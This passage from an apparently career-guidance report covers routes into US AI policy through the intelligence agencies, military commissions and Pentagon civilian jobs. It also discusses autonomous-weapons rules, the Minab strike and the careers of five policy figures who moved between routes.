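The Director of National Intelligence traditionally deals with foreign threats. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Trump gave Jay Clayton a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy too, by putting him in charge of the White House task force on AI in October 2026. Clayton, a lawyer who used to regulate the stock market, had become Director of National Intelligence only in August. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that he was also due to take temporary charge of that office in November, while the nominee to run it, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation.

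The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Counting from Clayton's appointment on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. One of the task force's aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to a Wall Street Journal article relayed in AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. The Associated Press reported that Trump wants the task force to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies.

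This makes little direct difference to a new analyst. Taking a job at the CIA or ODNI doesn't make someone a member of the task force, and a person who applied in December 2026 would probably still be in vetting when the report was due. The indirect effects could be larger. Clayton can ask the agencies for analysis and use it in meetings about American AI companies, so reports on foreign AI may reach more influential readers. ODNI staff may also end up helping with domestic policy, though few of them joined to do that.

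The same arrangement makes the rule against recommending policy harder to follow. Clayton must give the president objective intelligence while leading work on a policy which that intelligence might undermine. If the task force favoured light regulation to keep ahead of China, an analyst who thought China was far behind would have to give evidence against the policy to the person responsible for defending it. There is no public sign that Clayton has pressured analysts over AI, and Gold reported in October that people familiar with his work as chair mostly viewed it positively. IANS's *Trump's DNI pick vows leaner spy office, stronger coordination* (2026) reports that he promised at his July confirmation hearing to limit ODNI to oversight and coordination, but running the president's AI policy seems to fall outside both roles.

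### Staff cuts since 2025

ODNI has shrunk more than almost any other part of the intelligence community. It had more than 1,000 staff before Tulsi Gabbard became director in 2025, and she cut about 40% of them, according to *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* (Banco, 2026). Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence background. In his first round of cuts, Pulte fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (CBS News).

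On 28 July, hours before the Senate voted to confirm Clayton, Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction and said that a fifth, "near final" round of terminations was under way, but he did not disclose how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). If the 30% applied to the staff remaining after Gabbard's cuts, ODNI lost about 58% of its workforce overall. If Pulte was using an earlier headcount, the loss could be higher or lower.

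ODNI's spokeswoman said Gabbard's cuts had saved nearly $1 billion and made the office more efficient. Some Republicans, including Tom Cotton, the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, would like to abolish the office. They consider it an extra layer of bureaucracy on top of agencies that already do the work. Abolition would need a law, so it probably became less likely when Democrats won the Senate.

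Other agencies have shed staff more slowly. In May 2025, the press reported plans to cut about 1,200 jobs at the CIA over several years and up to 2,000 civilian jobs at the NSA that year. By September 2026, the NSA was reportedly asking former staff to come back (Francis, 2026, *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*). Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director who announced the AI Security Center, thought the agency's reorganisation was probably necessary to keep up with faster cyberattacks, but warned that many staff were nearing retirement (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). An engineer who applies now may therefore find more vacancies than the cuts suggest, but fewer experienced people to learn from.

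The damage to joint analysis may matter more than the headcount. In May 2025 Gabbard fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy, a few weeks after the council contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States. Gabbard's office accused the council of politicising intelligence, while critics thought she was punishing analysts for an unwelcome conclusion. Banco reported that relations between ODNI and the CIA then became so bad that the CIA stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments.

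Clayton has since tried to calm things down. He has fired or reassigned several officials, installed a new chief operating officer and closed a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), a summary of a New York Times article. He also cancelled a plan to turn the office of the official who runs the president's daily briefing into a private dining room. The upheaval makes ODNI a risky first employer. It is safer to join the CIA or another agency and go to ODNI on loan, as 45 of the 51 people in Pulte's first round had done.

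### Secrecy and the review of later writing

A former analyst can tell a think tank that they covered Chinese technology at the CIA, but can't show anyone their best reports. This is a serious problem when an employer such as CSET asks for writing samples. It also leaves the analyst with a weaker public reputation. After six years, a researcher outside government might have 15 papers and a following, while an equally able analyst has a job title and a few colleagues who can vouch for them.

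The lifelong review of writing that comes with SCI access covers op-eds, speeches and books, and authors must submit a draft before showing it to an editor. The CIA also reviews CVs. Reviewers may take weeks over a short article and far longer over a book. A four-week review could have delayed an op-ed about the safety accord of September 2026 until the debate was over.

The courts have supported these rules. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without permission. The government did not claim in court that the book contained any classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over everything he had earned from it. Five former officials sued in 2019, arguing that reviewers were slow and arbitrary and that the system violated free speech. They lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 2022.

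Secrecy also makes it harder to report wrongdoing. Staff can legally take complaints to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, but they need to know they have this right. According to Wagner (2026), in *Watchdog*, a watchdog found in August 2026 that the NSA's secrecy agreements did not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency routinely failed to teach employees their rights. The administration was considering a standard secrecy agreement for staff across the government, so reporting wrongdoing may become harder outside intelligence too.

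Entry is also slow, and candidates usually can't speed up the clearance or the polygraph. Someone who wants to write about AI policy in public can do so while waiting, since work published before joining stays on their record.

### Objections of conscience

Some people who would be good at the job refuse it because they object to what the agencies do, including surveillance. Under a power known as Section 702, agencies can read the emails of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, and they collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had also been secretly collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. AI makes this worry more serious, because software can now search and summarise far more conversations than analysts could read.

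Others object to covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The CIA helped overthrow an elected Iranian prime minister in 1953. After the September 2001 attacks, it held suspects in secret prisons and tortured some of them. A Senate committee reported in 2014 that the brutal methods had not been effective for getting information, a finding the CIA disputed.

Former officers defend the work in several ways. James Olson, who spent his career in the CIA's clandestine service, argued in *Fair Play* (2006) that spying is morally justified when it protects a decent country from dangerous enemies, though he admitted that good people disagree about particular operations. Michael Hayden, who directed both the NSA and the CIA, argued that the public expects agencies to use all the power the law gives them, and blames them after an attack if they have not. Others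 point out that the president has to approve covert action, that members of Congress must be told about it, and that most analysts have nothing to do with it.

Oversight is more reassuring for some surveillance programmes than for others. In 2014 an independent government board found that Section 702 had been valuable and was basically lawful. It could not find a terrorism investigation in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference, and thought that programme had no sound legal basis. Members of Congress and judges had known about the phone records programme for years before Snowden told the public. An analyst who relies on overseers to catch abuses therefore takes a moral risk, even if their own work is harmless.

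Thinking about this is easier before accepting an offer than halfway through an assignment. Someone unwilling to help choose targets for drone strikes might still be happy studying Chinese chip factories, but should ask whether staff can turn down a transfer. They should also accept that they won't always learn how others used their reports.

### Which skills the work rewards

The most important skill for analysts is writing clearly and quickly. An official may read only two paragraphs on a new Chinese model, so the analyst has to decide which of 40 technical details affects the official's decision. Foreign languages help, particularly Chinese. Technical knowledge is valuable when the analyst can use it to judge a claim, for example by working out whether a lab had enough chips to train the model it described.

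Temperament matters too. Analysts have to let people at other agencies rewrite their work, and the finished report rarely carries their names. Good analysts argue hard about the evidence and then help improve the conclusion even if they disagree with it. Technical staff also need patience, because a tool that takes a week to install at a startup might take months on a classified network.

People can learn to judge probabilities. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and wars. The winning team, led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, found that about an hour's training made forecasts roughly a tenth more accurate, and that people did better in groups. Public forecasting websites now let anyone practise on questions about AI. A few years of scored predictions would give a recruiter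 good evidence of this skill, and later employers could read them too, unlike anything written at the CIA.

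## Serving in the military or as a Pentagon civilian

The people who buy, test and use military AI settle many questions that laws and presidential orders leave open. They can be full-time officers, part-time reservists or civilians. Officers lead others early in their careers, but owe years of service and go where the military sends them. Civilians can resign and usually start on higher pay. Advertisements for these jobs often refer to the Department of War, the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department.

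### Becoming an officer

A commission makes someone a military officer and commits them to a period of service. Most new officers receive their commission at or soon after university. Students at civilian universities can join the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which adds military classes and summer training to an ordinary degree and may pay their tuition. West Point and the other service academies are free universities for future officers. Graduates of any university can apply to officer candidate school, which takes 12 weeks in the Army, usually after basic training.

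New officers generally owe eight years in total, but they can spend some of that time in the reserves.

| Route | Service owed | Age limit | Starting pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army ROTC with a scholarship | 8 years, typically 4 full-time | Under 31 in the year of commissioning | About $49,800 a year |
| West Point | 8 years, 5 full-time | Under 23 on entry | About $49,800 |
| Army officer candidate school | 8 years, typically 3 full-time | 32 | About $49,800 |
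| Army Reserve after ROTC | 8 years part-time | Under 31 in the year of commissioning | About $8,600 |
| Army direct commission as a cyber captain | 8 years, at least 3 full-time (2017 terms) | 54 with a waiver | About $66,400 |
| War Force (civilian) | None, but the job lasts 2 years | No upper limit | From $125,776 |

The under-31 limit comes from a 2025 U.S. Army recruiting page for cyber officers. The military pay figures cover only basic pay. Full-time officers also get free health care and tax-free allowances for food and housing, which can add more than $2,000 a month in an expensive city. Some training lengthens the service commitment. Air Force pilots, for example, owe ten years after finishing flight school. The rules vary between services and some limits can be waived, so it is important to get the terms in writing.

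Reservists normally serve one weekend a month and about two weeks a year, so a think tank researcher can learn how a military unit works without giving up a civilian career. But the president can call reservists up for full-time duty, possibly abroad.

New officers don't choose their jobs. The Army assigns cadets to one of 17 branches based on their preferences and abilities, according to the U.S. Army's *Talent-Based Branching*. A computer science graduate who asks for cyber operations could end up in the artillery, and even a cyber officer may spend four years defending networks without working on AI policy.

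### Direct commissions for specialists

Experienced civilians can skip most of this by applying for a direct commission, which the military has long offered to doctors, lawyers and chaplains. The Army now uses direct commissions for fields such as cyber operations, data science and AI. The Army used to commission about 50 officers a year this way, and the process could take years. One selection board in May and June 2026 reviewed 60 candidates, according to *Army modernizes Direct Commissioning Program to accelerate access to critical talent* (Lincoln, 2026).

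Lincoln puts the time from application to commission at under six months, but the U.S. Army's *Direct Commission Program* warns that it may take up to a year. Applications for the March 2027 board are due by 21 December 2026, and those for the May board by 22 March. Successful applicants attend a six-week course, then a longer one for their branch.

Applicants need a bachelor's degree and must meet the usual fitness standards. Dual citizens are ineligible, even if they could get a security clearance. The Army bases starting rank on education and experience. To become a captain, a software developer normally needs at least five years of technical work, including three years leading teams. Some specialists in finding software flaws can enter as first lieutenants with three years of experience.

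A higher rank doesn't fully make up for lost income. Basic pay depends on years of service as well as rank, so a new captain from industry earns about $22,000 a year less than one who has served four years. An older Army cyber program repaid up to $65,000 of student loans over the first three years, according to the U.S. Army's *Cyber program graduate discusses fast-track to becoming an officer*. Applicants may want to ask whether a similar program is available now.

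Applicants should also ask how long they will have to serve. C4ISRNET's *Army offers direct commissions to boost cyber force* (2017) reported that directly commissioned cyber officers owed eight years of service, at least three of them on active duty. The Air Force Reserve has required its directly commissioned cyber officers to serve part-time for four years, then remain subject to recall for another four without training.

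The Army wants technical officers more than policy advisers. In *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*, an official told Task & Purpose that the programme was mainly looking for lieutenants and captains to help operational units with technical work.

### The Army's AI officers

The Army created a specialty for AI and machine learning officers, called 49B, on 31 October 2025. Officers with a few years of service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026 to transfer into it, and those selected were due to change jobs by 1 October, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). Candidates with strong technical or academic backgrounds had an advantage.

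Officers in the Army's new AI and machine learning career path get graduate-level training and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. Their future work could include helping commanders make decisions faster, planning supplies and managing robots, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). The job is mostly to make AI work in the Army, but an officer who has seen a model fail during an exercise could later be a valuable adviser to the people writing rules for AI.

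Students can't count on entering this specialty straight from university. The usual plan would be to join another branch, do well there for several years and then apply. The May and June board for direct commissions also considered civilian candidates for AI, so an experienced engineer may have a shorter route.

The Army has a separate job for robotics technicians, who help combat units use drones and other unmanned systems. *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the first ten graduated in 2026. They are warrant officers, technical experts who rank below commissioned officers and usually spend their careers in one speciality. Someone who would rather work on autonomous systems than command people may prefer this job, though it is further from policy.

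### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, a rank that takes most officers about 16 years to reach. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, joined a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They had no military background and were due to attend a two-week course.

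Their companies had a lot to gain from the Army. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI. Meta had just announced a plan to pursue military contracts with Anduril, a defence company, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony. The executives did not have to withdraw from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com article. The Army initially said they would not make purchasing decisions. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com broadly supported bringing technologists into uniform, but nearly all had concerns about how the Army had done it.

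The Army gave a stronger answer in June 2026, when it added three more executives. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that members must stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially and take ethics training every year (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Lawyers review each task, and members may not help choose suppliers. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said Sankar could not work on AI programmes as a reservist and had advised on managing talent instead.

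These rules address the most obvious abuse, an officer steering a contract to their own company, but they do less about knowledge and contacts. An executive who spends a week with an Army division may learn what it will want to buy next year and bring that knowledge back to their company. Because the financial disclosures are confidential, outsiders can't check whether members have withdrawn from everything they should. But neither Military.com nor DefenseScoop identified a contract that a company had won because of the unit.

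The Army says the first four influenced its work on munitions supplies, industrial investment, autonomous systems and defences against drones, but it has published few details. Miller also said they had helped the Army place software developers in operational units.

Few readers could join Detachment 201, which is for senior executives with at least ten years in industry and is not accepting applications. Its members are lieutenant colonels. That rank is important in an ordinary Army unit, but Military.com described it as often the minimum needed to enter the room at the Pentagon.

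### War Force and other civilian jobs

The Pentagon had about 695,000 civilian employees in January 2026, nearly 11% fewer than in December 2024, according to Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*. About 7,600 of the people who left worked in information technology.

On 30 June 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management launched War Force to hire hundreds of software engineers, particularly those with AI skills. War Force is part of Tech Force, but its hires are in addition to Tech Force's target of 1,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*. Some of the engineers will work directly with military units. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which helps the rest of the department adopt AI, expected to use many of the hires.

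War Force jobs are at grade GS-14, last two years and can be extended to four. Hires have no right to another federal job afterwards. They must be US citizens who can get a Secret or Top Secret clearance, but they don't need a degree. According to the USAJOBS advertisement, applicants complete a questionnaire, a test of general skills and a 90-minute coding test. Those who pass go on to a résumé review and then an interview. Agencies pick from a list of everyone who qualifies, with veterans placed ahead of other candidates.

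The salary starts at $125,776 and can reach nearly $200,000, depending on location and the agency's pay system. The first round closed on 17 July 2026, a week later than the date in OPM's press release, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. For future applicants, the job advertisement is therefore a better guide than the press release.

The jobs will mostly involve building software, as in the rest of Tech Force, and are probably further from policy than the government has made them sound. Tucker (2026) reported in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* that the announcement promised recruits exposure to "policymaking and national-scale impact". But the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says in *Build with us* that it wants people who care about "shipped capability, not policy decks".

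People who want to write policy should consider ordinary civil service jobs in the defense secretary's policy office, or the John S. McCain Strategic Defense Fellowship, which places recent graduates in civilian defense jobs. According to FederalGovernmentJobs.us' *IT Specialist (McCain Fellows) Job*, the fellowship has been open to permanent residents as well as citizens if they have a graduate degree from a US university, normally earned within the past two years. Federal jobs aren't usually open to permanent residents, and those in the fellowship still couldn't do work that requires a clearance.

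Academics can teach at the service academies and staff colleges. *Pushing the Boundaries of Your PhD*, by Gilbert, Gubitz and colleagues, recommends these jobs for their pay, job security and national security contacts, though it was written before the cuts of 2025. Faculty normally need approval from a public affairs office before they publish. A professor who teaches 60 majors a year at a staff college about the limits of AI may influence how they use it long afterwards, though this would be hard to prove.

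### Where military work meets AI policy

Suppose the Army wants a drone that can find and attack enemy radar trucks after losing contact with its operator. First, officers who specialise in planning what the Army needs write the requirement. They might demand that the drone turn back if it can't distinguish a radar truck from a bus on camera. If they leave this out, the manufacturer has little reason to include it, and adding it later will cost more.

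Acquisition officers and civilian colleagues then turn the requirement into a contract, choose a manufacturer and manage the budget. They can, for example, insist on a clause that gives the government access to the test data. Without it, the Army may have to rely on the company's account of how often the drone makes mistakes.

Testers decide what counts as good enough. A drone that succeeds in 198 of 200 trials in a clear desert might do much worse over a city in heavy rain, so the choice of trials matters as much as the score. Jobs in independent testing have become harder to find. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees that testing from 94 people to 46.

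Military lawyers review whether a new weapon is lawful, including whether troops can aim it at a specific military target. They also advise commanders on individual attacks. Civilians and officers in the policy office prepare senior leaders to decide whether the programme should go ahead. Commanders decide when troops may use the finished drone.

The Army gives direct commissions for several of these jobs, but only to people it can appoint as captains or above. An acquisition officer needs a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or business field, and eight to 12 years' experience managing products or complex services, including four in work relevant to the defence industry. Operations research, which uses mathematics to help commanders make decisions, suits most AI researchers better. Its preferred backgrounds include data science, AI and machine learning.

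### The rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Under the 2023 version, commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive requires realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development begins, and again before troops use them. Some are exempt from this senior review, such as systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive it in an urgent military situation. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot,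 though many people think it does.

The directive's history is a good argument for staff jobs as a way to influence policy. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the group that drafted the original version while working as a civilian in the policy office. A lieutenant in charge of drones that year would probably have had no part in the drafting and heard about the directive only after it was finished.

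The deadline that Trump's June memorandum set for updating the directive fell in September 2026. Candidates should look for the latest text and not rely on descriptions of the 2023 version, including the one above. They should also compare the versions, since an interviewer may well ask which changes matter.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone work together. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A new headquarters has few established procedures, so the first people assigned there may have unusual influence over how units train with autonomous weapons and report failures. Most of them will presumably be officers and civilians who already work for the Pentagon, since a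 student who enters ROTC in autumn 2027 will normally graduate in 2031, more than three years after the target date.

### What service teaches and when it pays off

A 23-year-old Army officer may lead about 30 soldiers, some of them ten years older. Few 23-year-olds at a think tank manage anyone. Officers learn to give clear instructions, look after people under stress and take responsibility when something goes wrong, all of which helps later in running a policy office.

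They also learn how equipment fails outside a laboratory. A drone's battery may last half as long in the cold, or soldiers may start ignoring a warning system that raises too many false alarms. Someone who has seen this will read a proposal to keep "a human in the loop" knowing how a tired operator behaves on a night shift.

Defence officials tend to trust people who have served. Miller gave this as one reason to put technology executives in uniform rather than hire them as civilian advisers, arguing that units respond differently to someone who shares their risks. He was defending his own programme, but many officials and congressional aides also respond differently to people who have served.

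These advantages take time to build. Army officers typically become captains after about four years, majors after ten and lieutenant colonels after 16. Many policy jobs at the Pentagon go to majors and above. Someone commissioned in May 2027 might therefore reach the Pentagon around 2037 and become a lieutenant colonel in 2043. They would change jobs every two or three years, sometimes to a post unrelated to AI.

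For most people interested in policy, leaving after the required service is more practical. A scholarship student commissioned in 2027 could leave full-time duty in 2031 as a captain, with leadership experience and probably a clearance. They would still have to learn policy work, and would compete with people who had spent those four years working in Congress or at a think tank.

Officers also have less political freedom than most civilians. Military law forbids them from using contemptuous words about the president, and Pentagon rules bar full-time troops from campaigning for a party. These limits can help someone who wants to work with both parties, but they make it hard to become known as a critic of the government's AI policy.

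This is a poor route for someone whose only aim is to influence AI policy. It makes much more sense for people who want to serve anyway or to specialise in military AI. An experienced engineer can gain some operational knowledge in two years through War Force, or part-time in the reserves.

### Fewer links with think tanks and universities

Officers now have fewer ways to meet outside experts before they leave the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon suspended its staff's participation in think tank events and tightened its review of requests to attend outside events. In October it told staff to send most communications with Congress through its legislative affairs office. A major who studies autonomous weapons can therefore no longer count on speaking at a conference or talking informally with a committee aide.

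The restrictions on fellowships may matter more. Officers picked for senior posts, usually lieutenant colonels and colonels, normally spend a year at a war college. Some could instead spend it at a university or think tank, where they had time to write and meet people outside the military. In February 2026 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would end these programmes at Harvard from the next academic year. He then extended the ban to other universities, including Princeton, Yale and MIT, and cancelled fellowships at several Washington think tanks.

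Hegseth argued that elite universities promoted ideas hostile to the country and the military. Critics think officers need to hear from people who disagree with them, and MIT is also one of the world's leading centres of AI research. Officers can still study at military colleges and Pentagon-approved universities, so they have lost particular contacts more than the chance to study.

It is too early to measure the effect on careers, since the first officers affected would have started their fellowships only in mid-2026. The change matters little to a lieutenant, who would have had to wait over a decade to be eligible for most of these fellowships. It is worse for a colonel two years from retirement, who might have used a year at a think tank to publish on AI and find a second career. The colonel may now have to wait until after retiring to look for contacts.

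Think tanks also lose out, because their researchers have fewer chance conversations with people who have used the systems they write about. This makes reservists and recent veterans more valuable as colleagues.

### The moral dispute and the strike on Minab

80,000 Hours lists the Defense Department among the departments most relevant to AI policy, but warns of "significant potential for harm" in working there and has recommended few jobs there. Yet its guide to US institutions counts the department among the promising places to work. The two views are compatible because the Pentagon's money and power make both good work and mistakes matter more.

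Opponents of military AI work argue that it makes killing faster and easier, and that engineers cannot control how commanders use their systems. Supporters reply that the military will use AI regardless, so it is better to have careful people testing it. Many also believe that the United States needs AI to deter China, and that better targeting can spare civilians.

Both groups can cite Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to identify objects in drone videos with AI. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting their company's involvement. Google let its contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, so refusing to take part did change what one company did. But other companies took over the work, Palantir turned Maven into a much larger system, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

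Maven then played a major part in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

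If outdated intelligence was the main cause, the case for working inside the military is fairly strong. An analyst might have saved the children by checking when someone had last confirmed what the building was used for, or an engineer by designing the software to reject old records. This work is unglamorous, and few people outside the military can do it.

If officials are right that warnings were ignored, however, someone in the system noticed a problem and the strike went ahead anyway. In that case, having conscientious people inside is not enough unless commanders listen to them. The Pentagon had also moved in 2025 to close offices dedicated to preventing civilian deaths, which makes it harder to argue that careful staff will get the support they need.

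The speed of the campaign is also concerning. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams were working at once and had presumably prepared some targets long before, so this doesn't mean anyone had only 86 seconds to check the school. But the faster a system produces targets, the more people it takes to check them properly.

Stricter rules on autonomous weapons would not necessarily have prevented the Minab strike. Directive 3000.09 deals with weapons that choose targets without further human action, whereas Maven helps people choose them. The laws of war still require attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. Anyone who wants to prevent a similar strike should therefore give at least as much attention to target lists, staffing and the authority to stop a strike as to autonomous weapons.

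People who build these systems may never learn what part they played, and a junior engineer on a two-year contract is unlikely to find out. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that even he didn't know what role Claude had in the strike, if any, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

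The evidence from Minab is too incomplete to show how far AI was to blame. It does show that a person's final approval is not a reliable safeguard against a terrible mistake, and that careful specialists can do much of the work that might prevent one. Someone could reasonably take such a job for that reason, or refuse it because commanders may ignore them.

Civilians can leave more easily than officers, which matters for anyone with doubts about the work. A civilian who objects to a project can resign. An officer must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but can't simply decline to take part in a lawful war they think is wrong. The military recognises conscientious objectors only if they oppose all war, so an officer who objects to one AI system or one campaign may still have to serve for years.

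## Moving between routes: careers traced and plans worked out

People who reach senior jobs in AI policy have often changed routes several times. What they learned in one job usually helped them get the next, but it rarely covered everything the new job needed.

### Five people who changed routes

Jason Matheny began his career in public health. He was working on HIV prevention in India when scientists announced that they had made the polio virus in a test tube. He started reading about the dangers of biotechnology and kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, who ran a small strategy office at the Pentagon. According to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), Matheny emailed Marshall, unsure whether he had the right address, and Marshall invited him to visit.

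A few years later Matheny joined IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and he directed it from 2015 to 2018. Managers there have to persuade reviewers to fund their programmes. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, he described this as a cross between defending a dissertation and pitching to a venture capitalist. Persuading reviewers was probably good practice for founding CSET in 2019. He had also helped lead the White House's 2016 plan for AI research, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, so he knew many of the officials CSET hoped to reach.

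Jason Matheny moved to the White House in 2021 and took over RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). By then he had both funded and used government research, as RAND's clients do. At IARPA he had championed forecasting tournaments, and thousands of analysts later used tools for pooling their judgements. British intelligence started a similar project, but Matheny told Statecraft that he knew of nothing like it still running in the US agencies. He thinks such projects fade away without a protected budget and a senior supporter.

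In 2020 Ben Buchanan was teaching at Georgetown and directing a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, according to MIT Technology Review's *Ben Buchanan*. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. He joined the White House in 2021 and was part of the small group that pushed for the 2022 chip export controls.

Ben Buchanan's research had given him the argument, but he didn't know how to get the government to act on it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls making a point in a meeting and being told that he had worked out the theory but this was practice. He had to learn whom to call, how to run a meeting and how to build a coalition of agencies. He was special adviser on AI from June 2023 until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About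 National Security* (2025). Buchanan thinks that plenty of engineers knew more about AI than he did, and that he rose because he could explain it clearly to people like the president.

Buchanan shares the credit for the chip controls with several colleagues. He estimates that the Biden administration hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. He also worked on the national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024, three months before the whole team left. Trump has since replaced it. Buchanan now teaches at Johns Hopkins University and advises Anthropic and other companies.

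Paul Scharre started in the Army, where he led a Ranger reconnaissance team in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2007 his unit came across a roadside bomb in Iraq. He told TIME that he expected a technician in a heavy protective suit, but a small robot rolled up to defuse it. According to Just Security's *Paul Scharre*, he worked on the Pentagon's civilian policy staff from 2008 to 2013. One of the first things he explored there was using robots to keep troops further from danger.

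Of the five, Scharre has the clearest claim to credit for a particular document, since he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. That work gave him the subject of his first book, *Army of None*. He joined CNAS in 2014 and began leading its technology programme in 2017, according to CNAS (2021). He is now its executive vice president.

Dean Ball moved much faster. He first wrote about AI for the public in the summer of 2023. Early the next year he left a career mostly in management to start a newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, and took a large pay cut, as he recalled in the newsletter's *Know Thyself*. He had also been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, according to MeriTalk, so he was not a complete outsider. After 16 months, when he had published 75 essays and had more than 7,500 readers, Michael Kratsios asked him to join the White House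 science office and lead the drafting of the AI Action Plan.

Ball's essays had prepared him well for the writing. He spent much of his first two weeks on a draft, and the final version wasn't very different. Getting the agencies to approve it was far harder, and his first meeting with them was "a disaster", he wrote in Hyperdimensional. He learned to settle the main points with each agency privately first, so that the meeting could deal with details. When agencies' comments conflicted, he had an advantage as the document's editor, because the editor decides which changes go in, as he explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

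Trump launched the plan on 23 July 2025, and Ball left the following month, after four months in the job. He missed writing in public, doubted he was the best person to carry out the plan and was about to become a father. He went to the Foundation for American Innovation, and in July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a team working on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

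Anne Neuberger reached AI policy through cybersecurity. She was an executive at a financial company before joining Defense Secretary Robert Gates's office as a White House Fellow, according to Security Magazine. She later spent more than ten years at the NSA, where she led an organisation of over 20,000 people, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Anne Neuberger*. She became the agency's director of cybersecurity in 2019.

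Anne Neuberger was Joe Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology from 2021 to 2025. At the NSA she had learned how foreign hackers operate and how to manage a large bureaucracy, and she needed both to coordinate agencies' responses to attacks. She brought together 71 countries to fight ransomware and related crimes, and was responsible for parts of AI policy, according to Stanford CISAC's *Anne Neuberger*. She is now a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

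### Why success stories are weak evidence

These five careers show what some moves required, but not how often such moves work, because nobody has profiled the people who emailed Andrew Marshall and got no reply, or who published 75 essays for 200 readers and went back to their old jobs. Most of the information also comes from the five people or their employers, who have an incentive to make the moves look sensible.

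80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), revised in 2023, has a similar weakness. Most of the mid-level and senior officials its researchers interviewed could describe a time when they made a large difference, but the researchers couldn't check these accounts. Officials also said they had more often stopped a harmful policy than created a good one. Official biographies rarely mention that kind of success, so they probably give a distorted picture of what good officials do.

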